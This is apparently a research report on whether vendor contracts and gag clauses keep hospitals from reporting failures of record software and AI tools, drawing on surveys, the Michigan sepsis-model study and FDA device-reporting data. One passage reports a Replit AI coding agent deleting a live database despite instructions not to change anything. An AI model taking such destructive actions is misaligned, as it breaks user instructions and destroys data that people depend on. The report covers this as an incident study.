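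The apparent doubling in the share of articles without a useful screenshot is also uncertain. There were 8 such articles in both periods, and the 95% interval for the change in their share runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points.

Many studies of record software have no particular screen to show, so it may be more informative to look only at articles where a picture would have been useful. If every article with a screenshot needed it, 6 of the 14 articles that needed one had one before the ban (43%), and 3 of 11 did afterwards (27%). With only 25 articles, this apparent decline of 16 points has a margin of error of about 37 points either way.

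### Timing and what the study measured

The later period began too early, with articles published in January 2020. The ban took effect at the end of June 2020, and ONC held off enforcement until April 2021, so 15 of the period's 40 months came before enforcement. Articles also take time to write and review, and Bapna and colleagues acknowledged that some of the later ones may have been submitted while gag clauses were still in effect. If that was true of half of the later articles, and the ban doubled the use of screenshots in the other half, the overall share would have risen only from 7.6% to about 11.4%, an increase the study had almost no chance of detecting.

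The study also had no control group. The pandemic began early in the later period and could have changed what researchers studied or how much access they had to hospitals. Articles from other countries about similar software might have served as a comparison, because researchers there worked through the same years without the American ban, but the search covered only American articles.

The count of articles that would have benefited from a screenshot is also hard to interpret. Bapna and colleagues pointed out that many authors may never have considered using one before the ban. If the ban encouraged researchers to describe faults in more detail, more articles would have met the test for needing a screenshot. The increase from 10.1% to 20% could then reflect greater openness, though the numbers are too small to support that conclusion either.

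The biggest limitation is that journal articles are a small part of what the rule protects. The rule gives its strongest protection to reports to agencies, accreditors and patient safety organisations, which a search of Medline would not find. The search would also miss an email from one hospital to another, which would have helped the Texas doctors with the disappearing notes more than an article. The ban could have made such messages much more common without changing the number of published screenshots.

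### Why researchers might still leave pictures out

Bapna and colleagues suggested three reasons for the lack of change: authors and publishers may be confused about the rule, they may fear retaliation, and hospitals may not want to upset a vendor they rely on for repairs and upgrades. The researchers didn't ask any authors, so these reasons are informed guesses.

Confusion about the rule is a plausible cause. The rule has several exceptions, and one depends on fair use, which even lawyers can find hard to predict. The annual notices went to customers, so they may have reached a hospital's contracts office but not its researchers. People had also misread their contracts before the ban. If confusion is the main cause, a clear statement from ONC or journal editors could help and would take little effort. Bapna and colleagues recommended both.

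Fear of retaliation would be harder to remove. The rule already forbids retaliation, so hospitals would have to believe that ONC could detect it and would act against it.

Dependence on the vendor would remain even if everyone understood the rule and trusted ONC to enforce it. If dependence is the main cause, confidential reports should have increased more than public ones, since the vendor is less likely to find out about them. Data from patient safety organisations might show this.

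A fourth possibility is that the hospitals themselves imposed many of the restrictions, as the earlier survey by Khairat and colleagues suggested. The ban left those policies in place at most hospitals.

### How far the ban reaches AI

The ban applies only to developers of certified health software, and only to their conduct regarding certified products. It probably covers an AI tool inside such a product. A hospital could publicly report that a sepsis alert had missed patients, because alerts are part of usability and users can see the missed cases. It might not be able to publish the developer's explanation that the algorithm had learned from unsuitable data, because ONC lets developers restrict public discussion of algorithms that run in the background. The hospital could still give that explanation to a government agency or patient safety organisation in a hazard report.

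The rule is harder to apply to AI scribes. Epic sells a scribe inside its record software, but the rule's protection for complaints about it depends on whether the scribe is part of what Epic has certified. The rule doesn't apply to a separate scribe vendor that has no certified products. Suppose such a vendor's scribe records a prescription for nifedipine that no clinician made, and the certified record system copies it into the patient's medication list. The record system's developer couldn't stop the hospital from describing how its system copied the error. But the scribe vendor's contract would still determine what the hospital could say about the scribe's original error, which is the more important fault.

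The difference matters because some scribe contracts contain terms that the ban would probably forbid. Veradigm treats customers' opinions of its scribe as Veradigm's confidential information. If the scribe counted as certified software, that term would conflict with the ban's protection for sharing users' experiences. PointClickCare's prohibition on sharing test results would probably conflict with that protection too, at least for tests of the notes that users see.

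The ban applies even less directly to model providers. A provider without certified products can warn a scribe vendor in confidence about a defective model update, and the ban gives the vendor no right to tell hospitals. Even when a certified product contains the provider's model, the rule lets the product's developer protect third parties' intellectual property in the product, within the same limits that apply to the developer's own.

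The exception for testing before release could also matter more for AI than it did for older software. A hospital that helps a vendor test an unfinished AI tool may have to keep its findings confidential during the trial. Once the product is on sale, the developer can no longer stop the hospital from discussing the six subjects, except through the other permitted limits. AWS's preview terms include no similar promise that early testers will be able to share their findings.

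### The October 2026 deregulation

On 26 October 2026 ONC released HTI-5, a rule that cuts back the certification programme. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

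The ban on gag clauses appears to survive. The contents list of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), names five conditions of certification: assurances, application programming interfaces, real world testing, attestations and insights. It doesn't name the communications condition. The fact sheet, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, identified by section number the conditions that ONC had proposed to change, and the communications condition wasn't among those either. Congress also wrote the condition into the Cures Act, so ONC couldn't abolish it by regulation alone. The attestation rules did change, but the fact sheet described the proposed edits as conforming ones, which bring those rules into line with changes elsewhere.

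HTI-5 removes the requirement for AI "model cards". The blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include who paid for it, what data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that certification will no longer involve checks on how developers monitor a model whose performance drifts over time.

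ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some argued that their real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety. This seems right, because a safety team investigating missed sepsis cases could compare the tool's results with the performance on its card, even if a doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's device review, so the agency won't necessarily fill the gap.

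Hospitals that want the same information will have to ask for it in their contracts, and the developer could insist that they keep it confidential. The change might also reduce what a hospital can publish. A card that any user can open in the software is arguably something users see, so the developer couldn't keep it secret under the communications condition. If the developer instead supplies the same facts in a private technical document, it could argue that they are software documentation and forbid the hospital to share them with other hospitals.

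## What surveys, interviews and case reports show about organisations that use AI

Surveys and incident reports suggest that hospitals miss many AI failures, or record them without mentioning AI. These sources contain very little evidence on whether contract terms also stop hospitals from disclosing failures, mainly because researchers have rarely asked. Some organisations have publicly criticised AI they bought, so disclosure is possible, but these cases don't show how often contracts prevent it.

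### How many hospitals check their AI

Hospitals can't report AI failures they haven't noticed. The best figures on how many hospitals check their models come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital technology. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of getting worse. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using these models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

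*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added answers from 2024. Its accuracy figure for 2023 is slightly higher than Nong's.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored most or all models after installing them | Not asked | 58% |

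Another 11% in 2024 had checked some or a few of their models for accuracy, and 15% answered "don't know", leaving about 3% that said they had checked none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, a nurse who suspects an error may not know whom to ask.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but counted more kinds of hospital as model users. About 47% of these hospitals did all three checks for most of their models, and 33% did none of the three for most of their models. Of the 33%, 28% were already using generative AI in their record systems.

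These figures probably overstate how well hospitals can spot failures. Only about half of the hospitals answered the 2024 survey. The researchers adjusted for size, location and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for how much a hospital cares about AI safety. A hospital could also answer yes if it had tested a model only once, before an update changed it.

The survey questions on checking covered predictive models, not AI scribes. A hospital can test a sepsis alert by comparing its scores with later diagnoses already in the records. Testing a scribe takes longer, because someone has to compare its notes with a recording of the consultation. Scribes have nevertheless spread very quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of hospitals used AI to document consultations in 2025, but didn't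 report how many checked the notes.

Nong's team suggested several reasons why hospitals skip these checks, but these did not come from the hospitals' survey answers. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists them as cost, lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires the checks. Benchmark clauses could be another reason, but the survey figures can't show whether they matter.

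### Errors that nobody blames on AI

In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in safety, quality, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Eleven people (about 9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

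The sample was small. ECRI released the results while promoting its new channel for AI reports, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. ECRI's announcement also doesn't give the number of errors reported to an outside body.

Pennsylvania is a better test of whether hospitals will report AI errors when they have somewhere to send them. The state requires hospitals to report events that harm patients or could have (Betsy Lehman Center, *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*). Hospitals and other facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025, according to the state's Patient Safety Authority (2026).

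For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Matthew Taylor (2025), a researcher at the authority, searched a limited sample of the state's reports for AI. In most of the reports he found, AI had prevented or detected a problem, for example by spotting something on a scan that a doctor had missed. He found very few in which AI had caused or contributed to a problem. In one of these, a new program sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to find an urgent result.

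AI may have caused few reportable events, but the Patient Safety Authority (2025) warned that the true number could be higher, because its analysts can miss AI's role if a report doesn't mention "AI" or the product's name. Staff may not know that a product contains AI, and may discover a bad recommendation only much later.

Gag clauses probably don't explain most of this gap. The large AI providers' contracts let customers disclose what the law requires, and a nurse filling in an incident form has probably never read the hospital's contract with its AI vendor. Pennsylvania hospitals already had somewhere to report, so a missing channel can't be the main reason either. The evidence fits better with staff not recognising AI's part in an error, though a search of the reports can't show how often that happened.

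Some of the remaining underreporting may have little to do with AI. ECRI included poor recognition and reporting of harm, and a culture of blame, among its ten main patient-safety concerns for 2026. A doctor who signed an AI scribe's false note may be reluctant to report it for fear of blame, just as a doctor who typed the wrong drug might be.

### Workshop evidence from Duke

The March 2026 white paper by Joyce and colleagues is the closest thing to interview evidence on how hospitals handle AI failures. It draws on an expert workshop held on 30 September 2025 and on separate calls with people from other health systems and policy organisations. The workshop's 28 listed participants came from hospitals, regulators, research bodies and AI companies, including Epic and Google.

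Joyce and colleagues concluded that poor training, weak governance and uneven trust in AI can lead staff to under-report failures or blame them on something else. Frequent software updates make this worse, because they can change a tool's risks after staff have learned what to look for. The white paper is good evidence that experienced people worry about these causes, but readers can't use it to rank the causes by importance because it doesn't record how many participants described each problem.

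It doesn't identify any contract term as a barrier. The closest it comes is to mention "legal disincentives" to open reporting, which it suggests policymakers could reduce with liability protections. The phrase probably refers to fear of lawsuits, so it would be wrong to count it as a complaint about confidentiality clauses.

The omission is only weak evidence that contracts don't matter. The workshop was about managing risk inside hospitals, and a hospital executive might not want to criticise a vendor's contract with vendors in the room. But participants who saw gag clauses as the main obstacle could have raised them in the separate calls, so it seems more likely that the clauses weren't the participants' main concern.

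To reduce misattribution, Duke Health, Duke University's hospital network, includes a flag for AI on its ordinary safety report form. When somebody flags an event, a clinician with AI expertise, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual review. The reviewer records the cause, severity, steps taken and whether the event could have caused harm. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as a tool fitting badly into the working day, go into a separate database.

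The flag still depends on staff suspecting AI, so it won't catch a false drug entry that looks like a colleague's mistake. But it lets Duke count suspected AI failures without asking staff to learn a second reporting system. Duke's leaders can see these counts by tool, location and severity on dashboards. Joyce and colleagues don't report any of the counts, so another hospital using the same tool can't learn from their paper how often it failed at Duke.

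### Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital publishing poor results for a vendor's AI involves an Epic model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and published the results in June 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

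The researchers compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert level Michigan had chosen, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Of those, 843 involved sepsis, so the model would have missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alerts would have been false alarms.

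The Michigan team also calculated the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. This is a reasonable objection to the number of missed cases, because a lower alert level would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. The objection is weaker against the 0.63 figure, which doesn't depend on the alert level. Part of the gap between that figure and Epic's own could still come from how each side defined sepsis, or from differences between Michigan's patients and those whose data Epic had used.

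Casey Ross reported in the medical news outlet *STAT* in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which can show that a doctor already suspects an infection. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The published criticism probably contributed to these changes, although Epic may have already planned some of them.

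Michigan had several advantages that most hospitals lack. It had the records and statisticians to run a large test, and its researchers build their careers on publishing. The study measured a tool's accuracy and contained no claim that the hospital had injured a particular patient, so it created less legal risk than a report of a drug error. A large university hospital is also an important customer, which may make a vendor less willing to punish it.

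The law may also have helped, but it probably wasn't decisive. The study appeared less than three months after the federal government began to enforce its ban on gag clauses in health record software. However, members of the same group had already posted a study of another Epic tool, which predicts whether patients will deteriorate, in April 2020, before the ban took effect.

The lack of similar published tests from other hospitals is harder to explain. Hundreds of hospitals had the sepsis model, but Michigan's evaluation was one of the first independent ones to appear in a journal. Many hospitals probably never tested the model. Others may have found that it worked well enough, lacked the time to write a paper, or decided not to upset Epic. The published study doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

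### Three more recent disclosures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions not to change anything. Lemkin described the failure on social media and named Replit. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

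This is close to the best result a public report can have, because other customers heard about the danger and the vendor changed the product. But Lemkin was unusually free to complain. He had a large audience, had no patients who might sue, and could easily switch to another tool. A hospital whose AI scribe is part of its record system has none of these advantages.

Deloitte's Australian firm was much less open about a failure the same year. It had written a report on the welfare system for a government department under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report didn't mention AI until the department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through the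 department's Microsoft Azure account. Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee.

The supplier's contract probably had little to do with the original omission. The corrected report named both the model and Microsoft's service, and there is no public sign that the model's developer or Microsoft objected. Deloitte had a more obvious reason to say nothing, since the errors were embarrassing and its client was paying for expert work. It may not have noticed the errors before Rudge did. It later admitted that references were wrong but didn't publicly blame the AI.

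Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, who had earlier published videos of doctors struggling with record software, gave a more limited warning about AI scribes. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes him telling an event hosted by Duke that MedStar's evaluations found multiple errors in each patient encounter. Some draft notes left out critical information, and others added information that didn't belong.

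Ratwani's statement shows that a hospital researcher can discuss scribe errors in public, but the quoted remarks describe kinds of error without naming a product. A confidentiality clause could explain the omission, as could ordinary caution or a wish to talk about scribes in general.

### Who supplies the public incident databases

The two public databases of AI incidents that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* depend mostly on the news rather than on reports by deployers. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, had received 5,866 submissions for its 1,460 incidents. Only 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of those submissions, an average of 40 each. Most contributors who described their methods had read an article about an incident and sent it in. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,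 runs the other database, which is larger and uses language models to sort news stories.

The databases mainly record what journalists, courts and researchers have already made public, although some contributors may work for deployers and the 934 anonymous submissions could include tips from insiders. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reviewed 1,331 incidents involving children and found the same pattern, with every account coming through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, but outsiders can't study it if it stays inside the company.

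Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass through before it appears in an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's role and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Contract terms most directly affect the decision to report, although limited access to logs can also affect what a deployer records.

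Suppose 1,000 failures cause harm. Staff detect half of them, trace half of those to AI and keep usable records of half of the traced failures, which leaves 125. If they report 10% of these, about 12 become public. Either doubling the reporting rate or detecting every failure would raise that to 25. A database that receives 12 reports can't show which change would help, or that 1,000 failures took place.

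Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched AI incidents with documents that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 1,901 incidents for which suitable filings existed, the companies involved reported only 33 (1.7%) in those filings. Companies had warned investors about the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the AI, compared with 24% where they had only deployed somebody else's.

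Contracts are a poor explanation for that gap, even though it looks like evidence that deployers hide problems with AI they buy. A company can warn that AI can make mistakes without revealing a supplier's secrets. Companies have to tell investors only about significant risks, and one faulty tool may not be significant to a large company. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may also rely on general warnings about defective products. Five technology companies accounted for 76% of the incidents, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals.

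### Why published cases can mislead

When a contract clause keeps a hospital quiet about an AI failure, researchers have no public case to study. They hear mainly about failed attempts to silence hospitals, for example when an outsider notices the mistake. They also hear more from organisations like Michigan, which have unusual freedom and resources, than from small hospitals that asked a lawyer and decided not to report a failure.

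Suppose 100 hospitals with strict contracts and 100 with permissive ones each find a serious fault. Two of the hospitals with strict contracts publish theirs, and ten of the others do. A researcher who collects the 12 published cases will see that only two involve strict contracts. This could be because strict clauses prevent most disclosures, as they do in this example, or because strict contracts are rare. The researcher can't tell which without knowing how many hospitals of each kind found a fault and didn't publish it.

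Researchers could get the missing number from hospitals' internal records. If several hospitals used a flag like Duke's, researchers could calculate what share of its recorded failures each hospital reported to outsiders, and check whether that share differed by contract. The hospitals would have to let researchers read the records and the contracts, and the most secretive hospitals would probably refuse.

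An anonymous survey could reach more of them. Asking respondents directly whether a contract stopped them from reporting a fault might not work, because they could worry that answering would breach the contract. In a list experiment, researchers instead give people several possible reasons for not reporting a failure and ask only how many apply. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get a list with one extra reason, such as "our contract with the vendor". If that group reports an average of 2.1 reasons and the other group 1.8, a contract probably influenced about 30% of respondents, and none of them has had to say so individually. The method needs a large sample. With only 124 people, as in ECRI's survey, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

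## What medical device reports show about a legal duty to report

Hospitals must report some failures whatever their contracts say, and their record of reporting these also helps show how much contracts matter. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required American hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, and a confidentiality clause doesn't override that duty. A government audit in 1997 found that hospitals did not report device injuries reliably, which suggests that contract terms are not the main reason they stay silent about faulty products.

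### Who has to report what

The rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). They cover manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes most of the reports it receives in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

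| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
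| Hospital or other user facility | Malfunctions that hurt nobody | Voluntary | None |
| Individual clinicians and patients | Any problem | Voluntary | None |

A manufacturer has 30 days to report an event after learning of it from any source, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* A hospital that complains only to the manufacturer can therefore trigger a report to FDA, even if its contract forbids it to tell anyone else. But the manufacturer writes that report and decides whether a malfunction was serious enough to need one.

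Suppose an AI-enabled device recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. If the patient dies, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital usually has to tell only the manufacturer. If a pharmacist catches the mistake, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone, so contract terms can affect reporting most for near misses.

To reduce the fear of lawsuits, Part 803 also provides that a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device or the hospital's staff caused the harm. A hospital may still worry that a patient's lawyer will use the facts in the report.

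### Hospitals before and after the 1990 law

Manufacturers have had to report device problems to FDA since December 1984, but hospitals had no such duty at first. For *Medical Devices* (1986), GAO asked a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems in 1984 with ten kinds of device. The hospitals described more than 1,100 problems, 9% of which had injured somebody. They had reported only 1% of the problems to FDA.

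GAO (1987) testified that hospitals told someone outside, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, about only 51% of the problems, and made 83% of those reports orally. They were more likely to report a design flaw than a mistake by their own staff. GAO also found that 53% of the health professionals it surveyed didn't know FDA had a system for reporting problems.

Manufacturers' early duty to report didn't work very well either. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in any given year since 1985, only about 25% of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report had done so. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and GAO couldn't measure compliance accurately.

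Hospitals' legal duty to report took effect in late 1991. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) examined FDA's records for the fiscal years 1992 to 1995. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 extra reports a year, but hospitals and other user facilities sent FDA about 3,200 a year, or 8% of that. They reported 978 deaths, while manufacturers reported 5,976. User facilities also missed the ten-day deadline for 40% of the 1,875 required reports of deaths and serious injuries that GAO could check.

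The gap of about 5,000 deaths is only a rough estimate of how many deaths the facilities should have reported and didn't. Manufacturers had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed their device had nothing to do with the death. Hospitals had to report only deaths that they thought a device had caused or contributed to, and could ask the patient's doctor. But FDA made its own comparison in 1993 and concluded that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding" by user facilities.

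Many facilities misunderstood their legal duty to report. A 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states found that only 46% knew about the duty. The Act didn't require at least 57% of the reports that facilities sent to FDA, such as reports of malfunctions, or of injuries that they should have reported to the manufacturer instead. The facilities that sent these unnecessary reports were clearly willing to report to FDA, though they may not be typical of those that sent nothing.

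FDA officials and people in the medical community also blamed fear of liability, particularly when staff might have used the device wrongly. Hospitals got little in return for reporting, because FDA rarely told them what it had done with their reports. FDA had few inspectors for more than 70,000 regulated facilities, and its final regulation didn't take effect until July 1996. GAO was studying a duty that many hospitals hadn't heard of and that FDA could hardly enforce. GAO's 1997 study didn't repeat the earlier hospital survey, so the two studies can't show how far the share of problems reported to FDA rose above 1%.

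The reports FDA did receive could be very useful. Between January 1990 and June 1995, it received 102 reports of people getting trapped in hospital bed rails, including 68 deaths. FDA then sent 94,000 copies of a safety alert to hospitals and other facilities. A single hospital might have seen one such death and treated it as a freak accident.

Hospitals still supply few of the reports directly. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, says that more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers. Many of those start with a hospital's complaint, and the law requires hospitals to send most reports of serious injuries to the manufacturer, so the figure doesn't prove that hospitals are breaking the law.

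Surveys of health professionals are more direct evidence that reporting is incomplete. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled such surveys and found that about 45% of respondents had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The size of this gap is uncertain because results varied widely and the two figures come from partly different sets of surveys.

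### Late reports and hidden reports

It is easier to check whether manufacturers report on time than whether hospitals do, because manufacturers must give the date they learned of an event. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared those dates with the dates FDA received 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022.

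Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and about 14% late, and the remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a figure of over 1.2 million late reports, but this includes the reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were definitely late, and 1,004 of those concerned deaths.

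Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports, so most manufacturers may be more punctual than one would expect from the total. Everhart and colleagues couldn't determine why reports were late, and their method can't detect events that manufacturers never reported. Hospitals' contracts probably didn't cause these delays, since the manufacturers already had the information.

For years, FDA also let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. The data went into a database that only FDA could use. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, a 2019 investigation, found that companies had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. A hospital that checked the public database before buying a device could have found a misleadingly short list of reports. FDA closed the programme in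 2019 and released millions of reports going back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

The FDA nevertheless kept allowing summary reporting through exemptions it never made public, according to a study in *The BMJ* described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly indicated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. In these cases the regulator had agreed to an arrangement that kept other hospitals uninformed, so changing the hospitals' contracts wouldn't have helped.

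### Reports about AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025. Only three had been studied for their effect on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). Reports from hospitals that use the devices are more important because there is so little evidence from before they went on sale.

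Very few medical device reports involve software-only or AI-enabled devices. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports on devices that consist only of software, with or without AI, among the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI-enabled devices with MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device.

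About 63% of those 943 reports concerned bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes or DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product category, in which the four largest categories account for about 82%, but both figures show that the reports are highly concentrated.

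The manufacturers of the two products with the most reports may be more careful about reporting, so those products aren't necessarily the worst. Some reports about the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and in the only two reports classified as deaths, the families gave no indication that the monitor was to blame. A patient-monitoring platform called WAVE had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

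More recent studies found no reports for most AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched for 903 devices in MAUDE and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826.

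Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had no report or notice in either source. A recall means somebody found a problem, so the lack of reports on these 22 devices didn't mean they were free of faults. The manufacturers may have found some of the faults themselves before any patient was harmed. Ren and colleagues also matched records by company and device name, so they could have missed some reports.

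Reports on AI are hard to find because device databases have no codes for it, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Researchers have to screen many of the reports by hand, which makes it hard to spot a weakness in an AI model that several vendors use in their products.

None of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general. The missing locations matter more for an AI tool than for a faulty pump, because the tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

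### Failures without a malfunction

FDA's database sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. These categories suit a pump that stops or a wire that breaks, but not an AI tool that runs normally while giving poor answers.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. Even a good device should be wrong about one in five patients given that prediction, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But if the device gives the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly overestimating the risk. A hospital couldn't detect this by looking at any one patient.

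Several common AI problems are visible only across many patients:

- *Drift* is a decline in accuracy as conditions change. A sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders for antibiotics could get worse if the hospital changed its rules on when to order them.
- *Bias* is a higher error rate for one group of patients. A skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might give more false alarms for people with pale skin, even if its overall accuracy looks good.
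- *Poor local fit* occurs when a hospital's patients differ from those whose data the developer used. A model built on younger men's records may work badly for older men.

Doctors may also find a tool so unhelpful that they ignore it. They are unlikely to report this as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and FDA may never learn that the tool doesn't work.

A hospital that wants to report drift or bias needs to test the tool on many patients, as Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. A benchmark clause can stop the hospital from publishing the results. Contract terms could therefore matter more for these problems than for broken hardware, since a hospital that finds bias in an AI tool may have no legal duty to report it, and its contract may bar it from publishing the finding.

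### The database in 2026 and the AI it leaves out

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database to replace seven older ones. The agency planned to move MAUDE's reports there by the end of May. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly, so the move may have taken longer.

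AEMS doesn't change anyone's duty to report, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It should make reports public sooner and easier to compare, and let people search device reports back to 1986, while MAUDE covered only the last decade. The firm also expects patients' lawyers to use the new tools to look for patterns. Other hospitals could learn of a defect faster, but manufacturers and hospitals may become more cautious about what they put in a report.

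FDA also gets reports from MedSun, a smaller network of hospitals and clinics that have agreed to work closely with it. MedSun started in 2002 and now has over 300 members (FDA, 2026). Its members may notice and report more than other hospitals do, so their reports can reveal a defect but may be a poor guide to how much the average hospital reports.

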